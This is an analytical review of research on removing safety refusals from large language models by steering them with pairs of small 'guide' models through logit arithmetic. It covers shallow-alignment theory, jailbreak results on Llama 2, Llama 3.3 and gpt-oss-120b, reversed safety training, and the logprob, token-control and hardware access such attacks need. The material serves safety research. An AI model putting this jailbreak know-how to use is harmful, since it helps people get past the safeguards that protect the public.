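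Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how the parameters change. When training raises the log probability of the correct token w, the upward push on that token's logit is

1 − p(w)

where p(w) is the probability the model already gives it. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. If it gives a later word 0.95, the push is only 0.05. A base model can already finish most refusals once they have begun, so the later words have little left to teach it.

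To check this, the researchers used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both kinds of answer, the probability that Llama base models gave to the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions. But it levelled off at around one half, where the push is still half its maximum, while the proof assumes values close to one. The mechanism explains why the effect of training tapers off, but not fully why so little is left later in the answer. Lyu and colleagues also argue that depth is only part of the problem, because a model tends to continue the course the text has taken, no matter where in the answer it began.

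Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a stronger conclusion about training that scores complete answers. Let h(t) be the expected harmfulness of the finished answer, given its first t tokens. Young proves that the contribution of position t to the training signal is the average, over possible beginnings, of

Cov( h(t), ∇ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

The covariance is over the possible next tokens, and its second term is the direction of parameter change that makes each token more likely. If the first few words determine whether the answer will be harmful, no later token can change h(t). The covariance at later positions is then exactly zero, so they get no signal from the harm score however long training lasts.

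The proof applies to the usual KL-penalised objective, with a penalty for harm in place of a reward. How well it describes a given model depends on how early in a response it becomes certain whether the response will be harmful. If a model sometimes starts to help and then stops, the first words don't determine the outcome, so training can affect the later words too. Developers can create such cases deliberately, as in training that deepens refusals.

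Ordinary preference data may make the problem worse. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the signal distinguishing better answers from worse ones is often concentrated in the early tokens, so even data unrelated to safety may teach models mainly how to begin an answer.

### Why a small guide benefits

To shift refusals, a guide pair needs one small model that refuses and one that does not. The guide multiplies the large model's probabilities by a ratio, and the KL divergence between the small models is the average logarithm of that ratio, apart from its sign. The falling curve Zhao and colleagues measured therefore also shows how the guide's influence changes over an answer. At the start, the small models disagree strongly and the ratio can reorder the large model's choices. Later, the ratio is close to one for most likely tokens, so the guide changes little.

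A small guide's main weakness is that it knows less than the large model. This matters less because the guide has the most influence over whether to answer, which takes little knowledge, and the least over what the answer contains. Zhao and colleagues make the same argument, writing that the text relies more and more on the large model's own abilities as the ratio approaches one. The guide still has some influence, and judging by the Llama 3.1 figures, one made from a base model and a chat model would keep altering style and formatting to the end of the answer.

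A refusal usually depends on more than one word, however. In earlier work that Zhao and colleagues cite, forcing Llama 2 to begin with a word of agreement succeeded on only 33% of requests. The model could still refuse in the next sentence. A guide pair of small models reads the same growing text as the large model, so if a refusal becomes likely again, their predictions differ again and the correction returns.

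### Treating refusal training as a distortion

All of this makes it plausible that a small pair could shift a large model's refusals, but it doesn't establish how well the subtraction should work. *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (Lu, Guo and Kong, 2026) offers a theory in which refusal training systematically distorts a large model's original predictions. Nobody outside the developer can see those original predictions, but a small model may be available both with and without the distortion. If the distortion is similar at both sizes, removing the small pair's difference from the large model's predictions gives an estimate of the originals. Lu and colleagues present this as a convenient way to model refusal training, and don't claim that training works this way inside the model.

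Their main theorem needs two assumptions, which they acknowledge are idealised:

- The small model without refusals is calibrated. When it gives a token a probability of 30%, that token is the undistorted outcome 30% of the time. This does not require much skill. A forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated in a town where it rains on 30% of days.
- The small model with refusals is right about the large one on average. Among all the cases where the unrestricted small model makes a particular prediction, the refusing small model's prediction equals the mean of the large model's predictions.

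If both hold, combining the three models gives predictions closer to the undistorted ones than the large model's own predictions are. With the usual logarithmic measure of error, the expected gain is at least the KL divergence between the two small models. This guaranteed gain is zero when the small models agree, because there is nothing to cancel, and it grows as they diverge. No other way of combining the three predictions can guarantee more under these assumptions. The best rule is ordinary logit arithmetic with α = 1, which other researchers had been using for years on intuitive grounds.

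The method depends mostly on the second assumption. Suppose that at some step a model can only decline or answer. The unrestricted small model declines with probability 0.05, and the refusing one with probability 0.95. Subtracting their difference divides the large model's odds of declining by 361. A large model that had declined 99% of the time would now decline 22% of the time, but one that had declined 99.99% of the time would still decline 97% of the time. In the second case, the difference between the small models is a severe underestimate of how firmly the large model learned to refuse. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) propose measuring this firmness directly, as the gap between the logits for refusing and for agreeing.

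Lu and colleagues also prove a version for small models that are only approximately right. The guarantee shrinks by an error term, which is the distance between the true undistorted predictions and the average corrected prediction. It stays positive only if the correction moves the large model's average prediction closer to the truth. This is reassuring if the small pair is nearly right, but the theory doesn't give the size of the error for any actual pair of models, which has to be found by experiment.

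### Does a small model's shift predict a large one's?

Researchers cannot check the first assumption directly, because they cannot observe the large model's undistorted predictions. A published base model is only a rough substitute, since it lacks instruction training as well as refusal training. The second assumption is easier to investigate, and its evidence is strongest for the kind of change that refusal training seems to make.

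Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, took Llama 2 base models and adjusted only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into logits, so that the output imitated the chat model's. The original 7B base model complied with 66% of harmful requests. With the new last layer it complied with none, the same as the chat model. Its accuracy on school maths problems rose only from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model. In one problem, the adjusted model set out three costs step by step, as the chat model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. The part of training that produced refusals was simple enough to fit in one layer, and the team also transferred this kind of change from smaller models to larger ones.

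Some evidence also comes from inside the models. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) learned a mapping between the internal states of small and large models. Directions associated with a behaviour in the small model kept their effect when mapped into the large one. In the proxy-tuning experiments, a 7B Llama 2 pair closed about 91% of the average gap between the 13B base and chat models, slightly more than the share it closed at 70B. The proxy-tuning results cover general helpfulness, truthfulness and maths, so they support the assumption only indirectly.

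Smaller and less closely related guides do worse. *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024) steered a 13B Llama 2 model on five harmless tasks. Guides based on the 7B Llama 2 model improved all five scores, while guides based on the 1.1B TinyLlama improved three and lowered two, in one case from 46.1 to 31.5. TinyLlama also came from a different developer, so size may not be the only reason for the gap.

The size of the shift can vary even within a family. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared base and instruction-trained versions of OLMo and Gemma models on fiction, and found that training changed the larger models' predictions less. For refusals, the shift may be greater in larger models. Zhao and colleagues found that the 13B Llama 2 chat model diverged more from their unrestricted 7B model than the 7B chat model did, and took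 this as a sign of stronger resistance. But models of different sizes differ in many ways, so comparing the 13B model with an unrestricted copy of itself would have been more informative.

The hardest test so far is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety rules. With a guide pair built on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, plain logit arithmetic succeeded less than 30% of the time, but a modified rule with the same pair did about as well as the unrestricted small model alone. Lu and colleagues point out that multiplying by ratios becomes unstable when probabilities are tiny and noisy. It therefore seems that the pair contained most of the necessary information and that plain logit arithmetic used it poorly.

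A small model's shift thus predicts a large one's fairly well when the two models come from the same family and had similar training, but much less reliably otherwise. For refusals, a rough prediction may be enough. A guide has to get many tokens right to reproduce a large model's maths ability, but it only has to change which token is chosen at a few points to get past a refusal. Lu and colleagues say that getting past refusals tolerates more noise than any other application of their theory.

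### Models that reason before they answer

A finding about first tokens might not apply to a model that reasons at length before answering, because its output rarely begins with a refusal.

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict from a reasoning model's internal state whether the model would refuse, and ran the classifier at every token of the reasoning. In several models with weak safety training, the refusal score rose and then stayed high through most of the reasoning, at about the level seen in well-trained models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, a pattern the researchers call the refusal cliff. Damping about 3% of the attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%, so the models could still refuse.

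The classifier may partly detect harmful topics, because it learned from refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. In that case, a high score would not mean that the model was about to refuse. The sudden drop in the score is harder to explain that way, since the topic stays the same. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, which did well on safety tests, showed little or no drop, and their refusal scores sometimes rose at the end.

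The opening of the reasoning also strongly affects the final answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) started models off with reasoning written by another model and let them continue. Scores are the percentage of final answers that a judge rated safe, across 313 harmful requests.

| Model | Own reasoning | Opening from the least safe model (1.5B) | Opening from the safest DeepSeek-distilled model (32B) |
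|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 35.9 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.2 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

A few paragraphs from a model about a twentieth of its size halved the 32B model's score. This method used only text, not logit arithmetic, but it shows that a reasoning model can depend on its first steps much as an older chat model depends on its first words. The newer Qwen3 model was more resistant and still answered about three quarters of the requests safely. Its score also fell when the opening came from a safe model, so part of the drop probably comes from continuing unfamiliar reasoning. Peng and colleagues trained models to recover from bad openings, so this dependence is not inevitable.

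Reasoning makes little difference to refusals when a request is plainly harmful. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, found refusal rates above 99% with and without it in DeepSeek, Qwen3 and GLM models. When they disguised the requests, reasoning lowered the refusal rate in eight of nine comparisons, by as much as 35 percentage points for Qwen3-8B. They attribute this to the reasoning text, which draws attention away from the original request as it grows. The Qwen3 and GLM results are more convincing than the DeepSeek ones because they compare the same model in both modes, while the DeepSeek comparison used two separate models.

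The KL curve changes shape when a model assesses a request before replying. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and then an explicit decision. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned models spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. This is roughly what Young's theorem would predict, because the harmfulness of the reply stays uncertain until the decision. The paper presents the change as removing the single weak point of a stock refusal phrase. However, a guide acts at every token, so it can still influence a decision that comes later. It has to stay effective through a longer stretch of text, but once the model has decided to comply, the large model again writes the rest largely by itself.

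## What experiments on removing refusals found

Three research groups have tested logit arithmetic against safety training, and one reached success rates above 99%. Such rates are weak evidence that the method is useful, because an unrestricted small guide already complies with almost every request by itself. Steering a larger model helps only if it produces better answers than the guide gives alone. The best evidence on this comes from a harmless test in which a large model learned to refuse maths problems.

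### Llama 2 and the first results

Zhao and colleagues released their attack results in 2024 and published them at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They steered five large chat models with pairs of 7B models. One model in each pair had ordinary refusal training, and the other was a copy they had retrained to comply. Their main test set, AdvBench, contains 520 harmful instructions. The figures are the percentage of these instructions that each large model complied with.

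| Large model | Before steering | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.3 | 99.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.2 | 99.2 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 67.7 | 99.2 |
| Vicuna 13B | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| InternLM 20B | 92.1 | 100.0 |

The two Llama 2 models refused almost everything before steering and almost nothing afterwards. The other three already complied with most requests, so steering had few refusals to remove. Zhao and colleagues count the five models as coming from three organisations, but almost all the evidence that a guide can overcome firm refusals comes from Meta's models.

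The result held up well for Llama 2. On two broader test sets totaling 780 requests, the steered 70B model complied about 97% of the time. Adding a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) left the rate between 96.5% and 100%. On questions translated into French, steering raised the 13B model's compliance from 38.0% to 95.0%. The researchers also briefly tested the newer Llama 3 70B, which complied with more than 95% of 100 questions.

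The choice of guide mattered much more. A 1.3B guide, which other researchers had made by cutting down the 7B Llama 2 model, got the 70B model to comply with 74.0% of the AdvBench requests. With the 7B base model as the guide instead of the retrained copy, the 70B model complied with only 35.7%. The base model was probably less effective for two reasons. It has no training in answering questions, so subtracting the chat model also removes some of the tendency to answer. It also does not comply with every harmful request itself, as Chen and colleagues found. The near-total success rates therefore depended on a guide that someone had deliberately trained to comply.

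Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues showed that this kind of check can badly overstate success. In this case, though, crowd workers read 100 answers from the steered 13B model, two workers to each answer, and their verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded matched the phrase check every time. It therefore seems unlikely that many of the 99% were refusals in unusual wording. It is harder to tell whether the answers were any good.

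### What the large model added

The retrained 7B guide complied with 96.5% of the AdvBench requests by itself. Steering the 70B model raised this rate by less than three percentage points and took roughly ten times the computation. Any benefit from steering a large model must therefore be in the content of the answers.

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of a random 30% of the answers from 1 to 5. They also scored answers with a reward model that other developers had trained on human preferences, reversing the sign of the scores so that a higher score meant a more harmful answer. The second test set, MaliciousInstruct, has 100 questions.

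| Judge and test set | 7B guide alone | Steered 13B | Steered 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AdvBench | 3.47 | 3.84 | 4.07 |
| GPT-4, MaliciousInstruct | 3.66 | 4.09 | 4.22 |
| Reward model, AdvBench | 3.36 | 3.85 | 3.90 |
| Reward model, MaliciousInstruct | 3.14 | 4.29 | 4.30 |

The steered models scored higher than their guide in every row, and the researchers concluded that steering draws on the large model's knowledge. If that fully explained the higher scores, the 70B model should score clearly higher than the 13B model, because it contains much more knowledge. But their scores differed only slightly when GPT-4 graded them and hardly at all when the reward model did.

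Another comparison in the same study makes the explanation look even weaker. The researchers also retrained the 13B Llama 2 model itself to comply without a guide. On MaliciousInstruct, the reward model gave this version 3.47 and the steered version 4.29. Both versions had the same pretraining, so unless the retraining damaged the model's knowledge, something other than knowledge must explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a high steering strength exaggerates the contrast between the two small models. A judge could easily rate the exaggerated answers as more harmful even if they were no more useful.

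The paper's own example of the scale, a pair of answers about tax fraud, shows that a high score can mean little. GPT-4 gave the guide's answer a 4 and the steered 70B model's answer a 5, the maximum. The second answer is more detailed, but it offers ideas anyone would think of, along with warnings about penalties and prosecution. Ratings from the crowd workers, who were not experts, correlated with GPT-4's at 0.47, so GPT-4's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in theirs.

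The steered models' answers shared few sequences of words with their guide's answers, so the models were not simply copying. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, the answers scored 0.79 on one test set and 0.86 on the other. These scores are hard to interpret because two answers to the same question will always be fairly similar, but they are consistent with the guide and the steered model mostly saying the same things in different words.

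### Reversing safety training

A retrained guide may not be necessary if the developer has published both a base model and a chat version. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) started from the base model and moved its predictions away from those of the chat model, which is ordinary logit arithmetic with the sign reversed. In most of the tests both models had 7 billion parameters, so the results concern what safety training leaves behind in a pair of models and provide little evidence about small models guiding large ones.

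The argument for the method uses the implicit reward from the theory of emulated fine-tuning. If the chat model has had safety training, harmful answers earn a low reward, and reversing the sign makes that reward high. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the more thoroughly a developer trains a model to be safe, the more harmful the reversed model will be.

Suppose, for illustration, that a base model is equally likely to give a harmful answer or a harmless one, and that mild safety training lowers the odds of the harmful answer to 1 to 4. Applying that whole change to the base model in reverse raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If stronger training had lowered the odds to 1 to 19, the reversal would raise them to 19 to 1, or 95%.

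The researchers tried the method on four model families from 2023 or earlier, with three sets of user queries. They compared it with three simpler methods that also needed no training, such as instructing the base model to behave maliciously. They used two automated moderation tools to identify harmful answers. The reversed models had the highest rate of harmful answers in 43 of 48 comparisons. Their average rate across the four families was 38%, compared with 21% for base models given only the malicious instruction.

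Half of those 48 comparisons used harmless queries, and the reversed models came first in all 24. A model that responds abusively to ordinary questions is harmful, but it doesn't much help someone planning a crime. On harmful queries, the reversed models came first in 19 of 24 comparisons. All five exceptions came from one of the moderation tools, which scores an answer without the question. The reversed models always came first with the other tool, which uses both. So the effect on harmful queries seems real, although neither tool checks whether an answer would work.

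Zhou and colleagues tested the claim about stronger training. They trained seven versions of a model on human preferences, doubling the weight on those preferences each time, and then reversed each version. A separately trained reward model scored the answers for safety. Over most of the range, safer versions became more harmful when reversed, as predicted. The prediction failed at the strongest setting, where the reversed models tended to write very short answers with little room for harm. A model that the researchers had trained directly to be harmful was much more harmful than these. The researchers suspect that adjusting one token at a time is too crude when the difference between the models is this large. When they raised the steering strength on the released models, the rate of harmful answers also rose at first and then fell, as the text became repetitive or nonsensical.

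Released models give the claim only slight support. Steering the Llama 1 base model away from Vicuna, a chat model not specifically optimised for safety, made 32.0% of answers harmful. Steering it away from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had optimised for safety, made 33.5% harmful. The figures were 41.3% and 42.2% with the Llama 2 base model. The differences are in the predicted direction, but they are tiny, and the two chat models differ in many other ways.

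The claim is roughly right within a range if harm means how often a model produces harmful text, but wrong if it means what a person could do with the model. The base model's knowledge limits what a person could do, and reversing safety training adds nothing to that knowledge, however thorough the training was. A developer who skipped safety training would not lower this limit, and would release a chat model that complied with harmful requests from the start.

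### Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss-120b

Lu and colleagues ran more recent experiments on harder targets. They tested steered versions of Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b on 200 harmful requests from each of two standard test sets. A trained classifier judged whether each answer complied, which is a stricter standard than checking that the answer contains no refusal phrase.

On Llama 3.3, the earlier forms of logit arithmetic still worked, and the new modified rule mentioned above did about as well. On gpt-oss-120b, the earlier forms all stayed below 30%, and only the modified rule matched the unrestricted 20B guide.

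OpenAI's more thorough training evidently hindered the older method. But the protection was fragile, because combining the same guide pair and target in a different way was enough to get past it. Developers who test a model against the published form of an attack could easily overestimate how well its refusals will hold.

Matching the guide's own compliance rate is a limited achievement, because someone who wanted only compliance could run the 20B guide alone on a fraction of the hardware. As with Llama 2, the reason to steer the larger model would be to get better answers, and scores for harmful answers are a poor measure of that improvement.

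### A model that refuses maths

Maths answers are easier to mark, so Lu and colleagues also tested steering on the Llama 3.1 models that Nikolić and colleagues had trained to refuse maths. They steered the 70B version with a guide pair made up of the ordinary 8B model, which answers maths questions, and an 8B model with the same training to refuse. If steering works, the 70B model should start answering. If it also gives access to the large model's ability, the answers should be better than the ordinary 8B model's.

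The problems came from a set of school word problems and three difficulty levels of a set of competition problems, with 300 problems for each. The competition problems separate the models better than the school problems, on which the 8B guide alone got 85% right and the steered model got 88%. All figures are percentages of the 300 problems, and the steered results are for the new variant.

| Competition problems | 8B guide alone, correct | Steered 70B, correct | Unrestricted 70B, correct | Steered 70B, gave an answer |
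|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 61 | 79 | 70 | 97 |
| Level 3 | 37 | 55 | 52 | 92 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 10 | 19 | 22 | 80 |

Each level had 300 problems. At level 3 the steered model solved 54 more than its guide, a difference of 18 percentage points, and at level 5 it solved nearly twice as many. The guide could not have supplied the extra solutions, so they came from the 70B model. The steered model solved nine more problems than the unrestricted 70B model at level 3 and nine fewer at level 5, differences that could easily be due to chance. As far as this test can measure, steering with the small models restored nearly all of the ability that the refusals had blocked.

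Ordinary logit arithmetic did just as well here, with 56% at level 3 and 26% at level 5. The choice of rule mattered a lot for gpt-oss-120b but made no clear difference for this model, which had simpler refusal training.

Lu and colleagues also ran the version used by Zhao and colleagues, which steers only the beginning of an answer and lets the large model write the rest. In one configuration, the large model answered 80% of the level 3 problems and solved 51%, again far more than the guide's 37%. This is good support for the idea that a guide mainly has to influence whether the model answers, since the large model wrote most of each solution without steering.

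The result is much better than the one for proxy-tuning, where a 7B pair closed only about half of the maths gap for a 70B base model. Removing refusals is the easier task because the target has already had all of its instruction training. In proxy-tuning, the guide had to supply some of the skill of working through problems. Here the 70B model already had that skill, and the guide only had to stop it from declining.

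The maths test is also easier for the method than an attack on a real safety-trained model would be. Nikolić and colleagues trained the 8B and 70B models on the same number of examples of the same kind, and the two then refused school maths at almost the same rate, 95.1% and 95.5%. In theory, the method depends on the small pair's difference predicting the large model's, and the matched training made this nearly true by design. A commercial developer may train each size of model differently, over several stages, and an outsider may have to use a guide pair that matches less well. A poorer match can lead to low success rates, as with ordinary logit arithmetic on gpt-oss-120b. The maths test shows that steering can recover the large model's ability along with its willingness to answer when the small pair is a good match.

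### How a jailbreak tax can be negative

Lu and colleagues found a jailbreak tax (the share of normal accuracy lost) of zero on the school problems and a negative tax on the competition problems. Most of the model's apparent improvement at maths after its refusals were removed comes from how the tax treats unanswered problems.

Nikolić and colleagues wanted to keep two questions apart: how often an attack gets an answer, and how good the answers are. They therefore defined the tax using only the problems that the bypassed model answered:

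tax = 1 − (correct / answered) / normal accuracy

At level 5, the steered model answered 80% of the problems and solved 19% of the full set, so its accuracy on the problems it answered was 19/80, or 23.75%. The unrestricted model's accuracy was 22%. The tax is therefore 1 − 23.75/22, or about −8%, even though the steered model solved fewer problems.

The comparison is uneven because the unrestricted model's accuracy covers all 300 problems, while the steered model's covers only those it answered. Lu and colleagues cut off every solution at 1,000 tokens, and hard problems need longer solutions. They treated the steered model's unfinished solutions as unanswered and excluded them, but counted the unrestricted model's as wrong. They acknowledge that this excludes a disproportionate number of hard problems and say it explains the negative values.

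Counting every problem, and treating an unanswered one as wrong, removes the effect.

| Competition problems | Tax on answered problems only | Tax on all problems |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −16% | −13% |
| Level 3 | −15% | −6% |
| Level 5 | −8% | 14% |

The hardest level now has a modest positive tax. At level 3, the remaining −6% comes from the same nine problems as before and is probably noise. The level 1 result is harder to explain. The steered model solved 27 more problems than the unrestricted one, too many to confidently attribute to chance, and selection cannot explain the difference because the second column excludes nothing. Perhaps the steered model wrote shorter solutions and hit the limit less often. Training the model to refuse maths and then cancelling the refusals seems very unlikely to have made it better at maths.

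The length limit probably also lowered the unrestricted 70B model's scores. Nikolić and colleagues measured the same model at 77.1% on level 3 and 44.5% on level 5, but in the experiments by Lu and colleagues it scored only 52% and 22%. Lu and colleagues also ran the model at reduced numerical precision, but the length limit is the more likely reason for such a large drop. The limit applied to both the steered and the unrestricted model, so comparing the two is still fair. But at level 5, about half of the problems the 70B model can normally solve were out of reach for both. Those are presumably the problems with the longest solutions, where a guide's small errors would have the most time to do damage.

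Even with these doubts, the tax from steering is far below that of the worst attacks that Nikolić and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that steering leaves the question unchanged, while those attacks reword it, often beyond recognition, and the model has to work from the distorted version.

### Longer tasks and dangerous knowledge

All of these experiments used short answers to single requests. Zhou and colleagues stopped their models after 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Lu and colleagues allowed gpt-oss-120b 2,000 tokens, which is not much for a model that reasons before it replies. None of them tested models as agents that carry out a long series of steps with software tools. People increasingly use models this way, and someone with harmful aims could do the same.

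Steering may work better over a long task because the guide can respond if a refusal becomes likely again at a later step. It may also work worse, because the guide adds small errors at every token and an agent may never recover from one bad early decision. Studies of attacks that rely on wording offer only a rough indication. Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost about as much performance as smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found that the average loss of performance fell from 33.1% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for the stronger Opus 4.6, but a preliminary test on an agent task still showed a loss of 40%.

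Dangerous ability is harder to measure than maths. None of the three groups that tested logit arithmetic had specialists check whether the harmful answers were correct, or compared what people could do with a steered model to what they could do with a search engine. Multiple-choice questions on biosecurity are a partial substitute, since they have known answers. On 1,000 such questions, Nikolić and colleagues found that the unrestricted 8B Llama 3.1 model got 69.5% right, the 70B model 79.2% and the 405B model 82.8%. Even if steering the 70B model with an 8B guide recovered the larger model's full score, the gain over the guide alone would be only about ten percentage points. Lu and colleagues found a wider gap between the same two sizes in competition maths, with a difference of 15 points on level 3 problems and the larger model solving more than twice as many at level 5. Steering a large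 model probably helps most with tasks that need difficult reasoning, and much less with looking up facts that a small model can already supply.

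## What access the method needs

Every model in the refusal experiments had downloadable weights, so the researchers could read all of its logits and choose each token themselves. People who use a model through a company's online service usually can't do either. DExperts made GPT-3 less toxic in 2021 using only OpenAI's service, so steering a hosted model is possible in principle. Whether it works depends on what the service returns, and by late 2026 the leading companies returned very little.

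### The requirements and which ones bind

Logit arithmetic needs five things:

1. the large model's token distribution at every step
2. control over which token comes next
3. a guide pair that isolates the behaviour to be changed
4. a vocabulary that the models share, or a way to translate between vocabularies
5. hardware that can run the large model

The vocabulary is the easiest to deal with. Models from one family usually share one, and byte-level sampling gets around the mismatch between families.

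A good guide pair takes more effort, since the best results on Llama 2 needed a small model retrained to comply. Developers of open-weight models often release several sizes at once, so a large model usually has a similar smaller model that could serve as a guide. A closed model may have a less similar open-weight model from the same developer, such as Gemma for Google's Gemini, but outsiders can't tell how similar the two models' refusal training was.

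The method needs a fairly complete token distribution. Suppose a service returns only the five most likely tokens, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, so all the other tokens share the remaining 0.03. Suppose also that the guide pair multiplies the probability of one hidden token by 200 and hardly changes the rest. The steered model should choose that token about two thirds of the time if its original probability was 0.01, but only about 2% of the time if it was 0.0001. The user cannot tell which case applies because the service does not return the token's original probability.

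For refusals, a short list may be less of an obstacle than this suggests, because the words that begin an answer are often among the refusing model's most likely tokens. But the user also has to control which token comes next. The guide's correction is different for every token, so the user would have to request one token at a time and send back the unfinished answer for the model to continue. A 500-token answer would take 500 requests and require resending nearly 125,000 tokens of partial answer. Many services don't allow this because they accept only complete messages and return complete replies. Anthropic used to let developers write the beginning of a reply, but it ended this option with its Claude 4.6 models, according to an essay published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher.

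Someone who sees only text could estimate the probabilities by requesting the same reply many times and counting the first words. This is impractical for rare tokens, because a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears about once in 10,000 tries, and the counting has to start again for the next token.

The last requirement is hardware. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a model takes up 2 gigabytes of memory for every billion parameters. Many people compress models to 4 bits per parameter, which cuts this to half a gigabyte per billion but makes the model slightly less accurate.

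| Model | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two 7B guides | 28 GB | 7 GB |
| 70B model | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| Model with a trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

These figures cover only the parameters, and processing long texts takes more memory. A high-end gaming graphics card has 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, so two of them can just about hold a compressed 70B model and its guides. Some open-weight models have a trillion parameters, and even when compressed, they need a server with several data-centre cards.

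Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters takes several times as much memory as running it, because the training program stores extra numbers for each parameter. A guide pair avoids the need for that extra memory, but it still requires the hardware that anyone would need to run the large model for any purpose. Home computers can't run the largest models, but anyone with some money can rent a suitable machine by the hour from a cloud company. Those companies know who is paying, but they don't normally read what a customer's program writes.

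For a downloaded model, the limiting requirements are hardware and a well-matched guide pair. For a closed model, the main obstacles are getting the token distribution and controlling the next token.

### What each level of access allows

| What the user gets | Can a guide steer the model? | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Not by logit arithmetic. A guide can only choose among continuations that the model proposes. | Read and filter requests and answers, close accounts, change or withdraw the model |
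| A few log probabilities per token | Impractical. Most scores are missing, and the user needs a way to choose each token. | All of the above, and stop returning log probabilities |
| All logits | Possible, if the user also controls the next token | All of the above, and stop returning logits |
| Fine-tuning on the provider's machines | Unnecessary, because the customer can change the model itself | Check the training data, test the tuned model, monitor its use and delete it |
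| Downloadable weights | Possible, but often unnecessary, because the owner can also retrain or edit the model | Almost nothing once someone has a copy, apart from going to court over the licence |

A guide has limited influence if it can access only the large model's text. If every continuation is a refusal, the guide can only pick a refusal. Weak-to-strong search uses text-only access, and its gains were modest.

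Full logits would make a hosted model much easier to steer, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned them when they wrote *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The amount of data may be one reason. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 4 bytes per logit, the logits for a 500-token answer would take up 200 megabytes.

Hosted fine-tuning gives customers more control over a model's behaviour than a list of probabilities does. But the tuned model stays on the provider's machines, so the provider can test it before anyone uses it and switch it off later.

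Providers of hosted models also have safeguards that work even when a model fails to refuse. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes classifiers that check for misuse in cybersecurity and biology while GPT-5.6 models are writing. They can block an answer or pause it for several seconds during a check. OpenAI also asks companies that build on its models to send an identifier for each of their users. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), a dashboard introduced in June shows these companies which identifiers had blocked requests. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI added monitoring for misbehaviour by the model itself, which can stop a conversation for review.

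These systems would make it hard to steer a hosted model in secret. Every request would contain the half-finished answer, and hundreds of one-token requests in a row would look unusual. A determined user might still succeed, since classifiers make mistakes, but the provider could close the account or change the service once it noticed.

### How closed services changed

Services used to return more information than they do now. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains how to get the log probability of each token in a reply, along with up to five alternatives. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that even limited outputs like these could reveal some of a model's hidden parameters, which the companies had not intended. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder or more expensive. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta found something similar at about the same time in *Logits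 of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They warned that tighter restrictions could also remove safe and useful functions, including ways for outsiders to audit a model.

At OpenAI, the biggest change came with reasoning models. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one developer points out that none of the company's reasoning models had returned log probabilities, starting with the first, o1-preview. According to the O'Reilly essay, OpenAI no longer provides any for its GPT-5 models, but there are a few exceptions. GPT-5.1 and several later versions can answer without reasoning first, and developers in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got some log probabilities from them. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log probability but often produced a server error when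 asked for two or more alternatives.

The GPT-6 family is divided in the same way. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for log probabilities when reasoning is on. The most capable models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, always reason, so they never return them. The cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, can run with reasoning off. The restriction doesn't apply in that mode, so they may still return log probabilities.

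In July 2025, Google briefly moved in the opposite direction by introducing log probabilities for Gemini models on its cloud platform, with up to 20 alternatives per token (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). That October, developers complained in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that the feature had stopped working for the Gemini 2.5 models without an announcement. Others reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for log probabilities from Gemini 3 and 3.1 had worked one day and failed the next.

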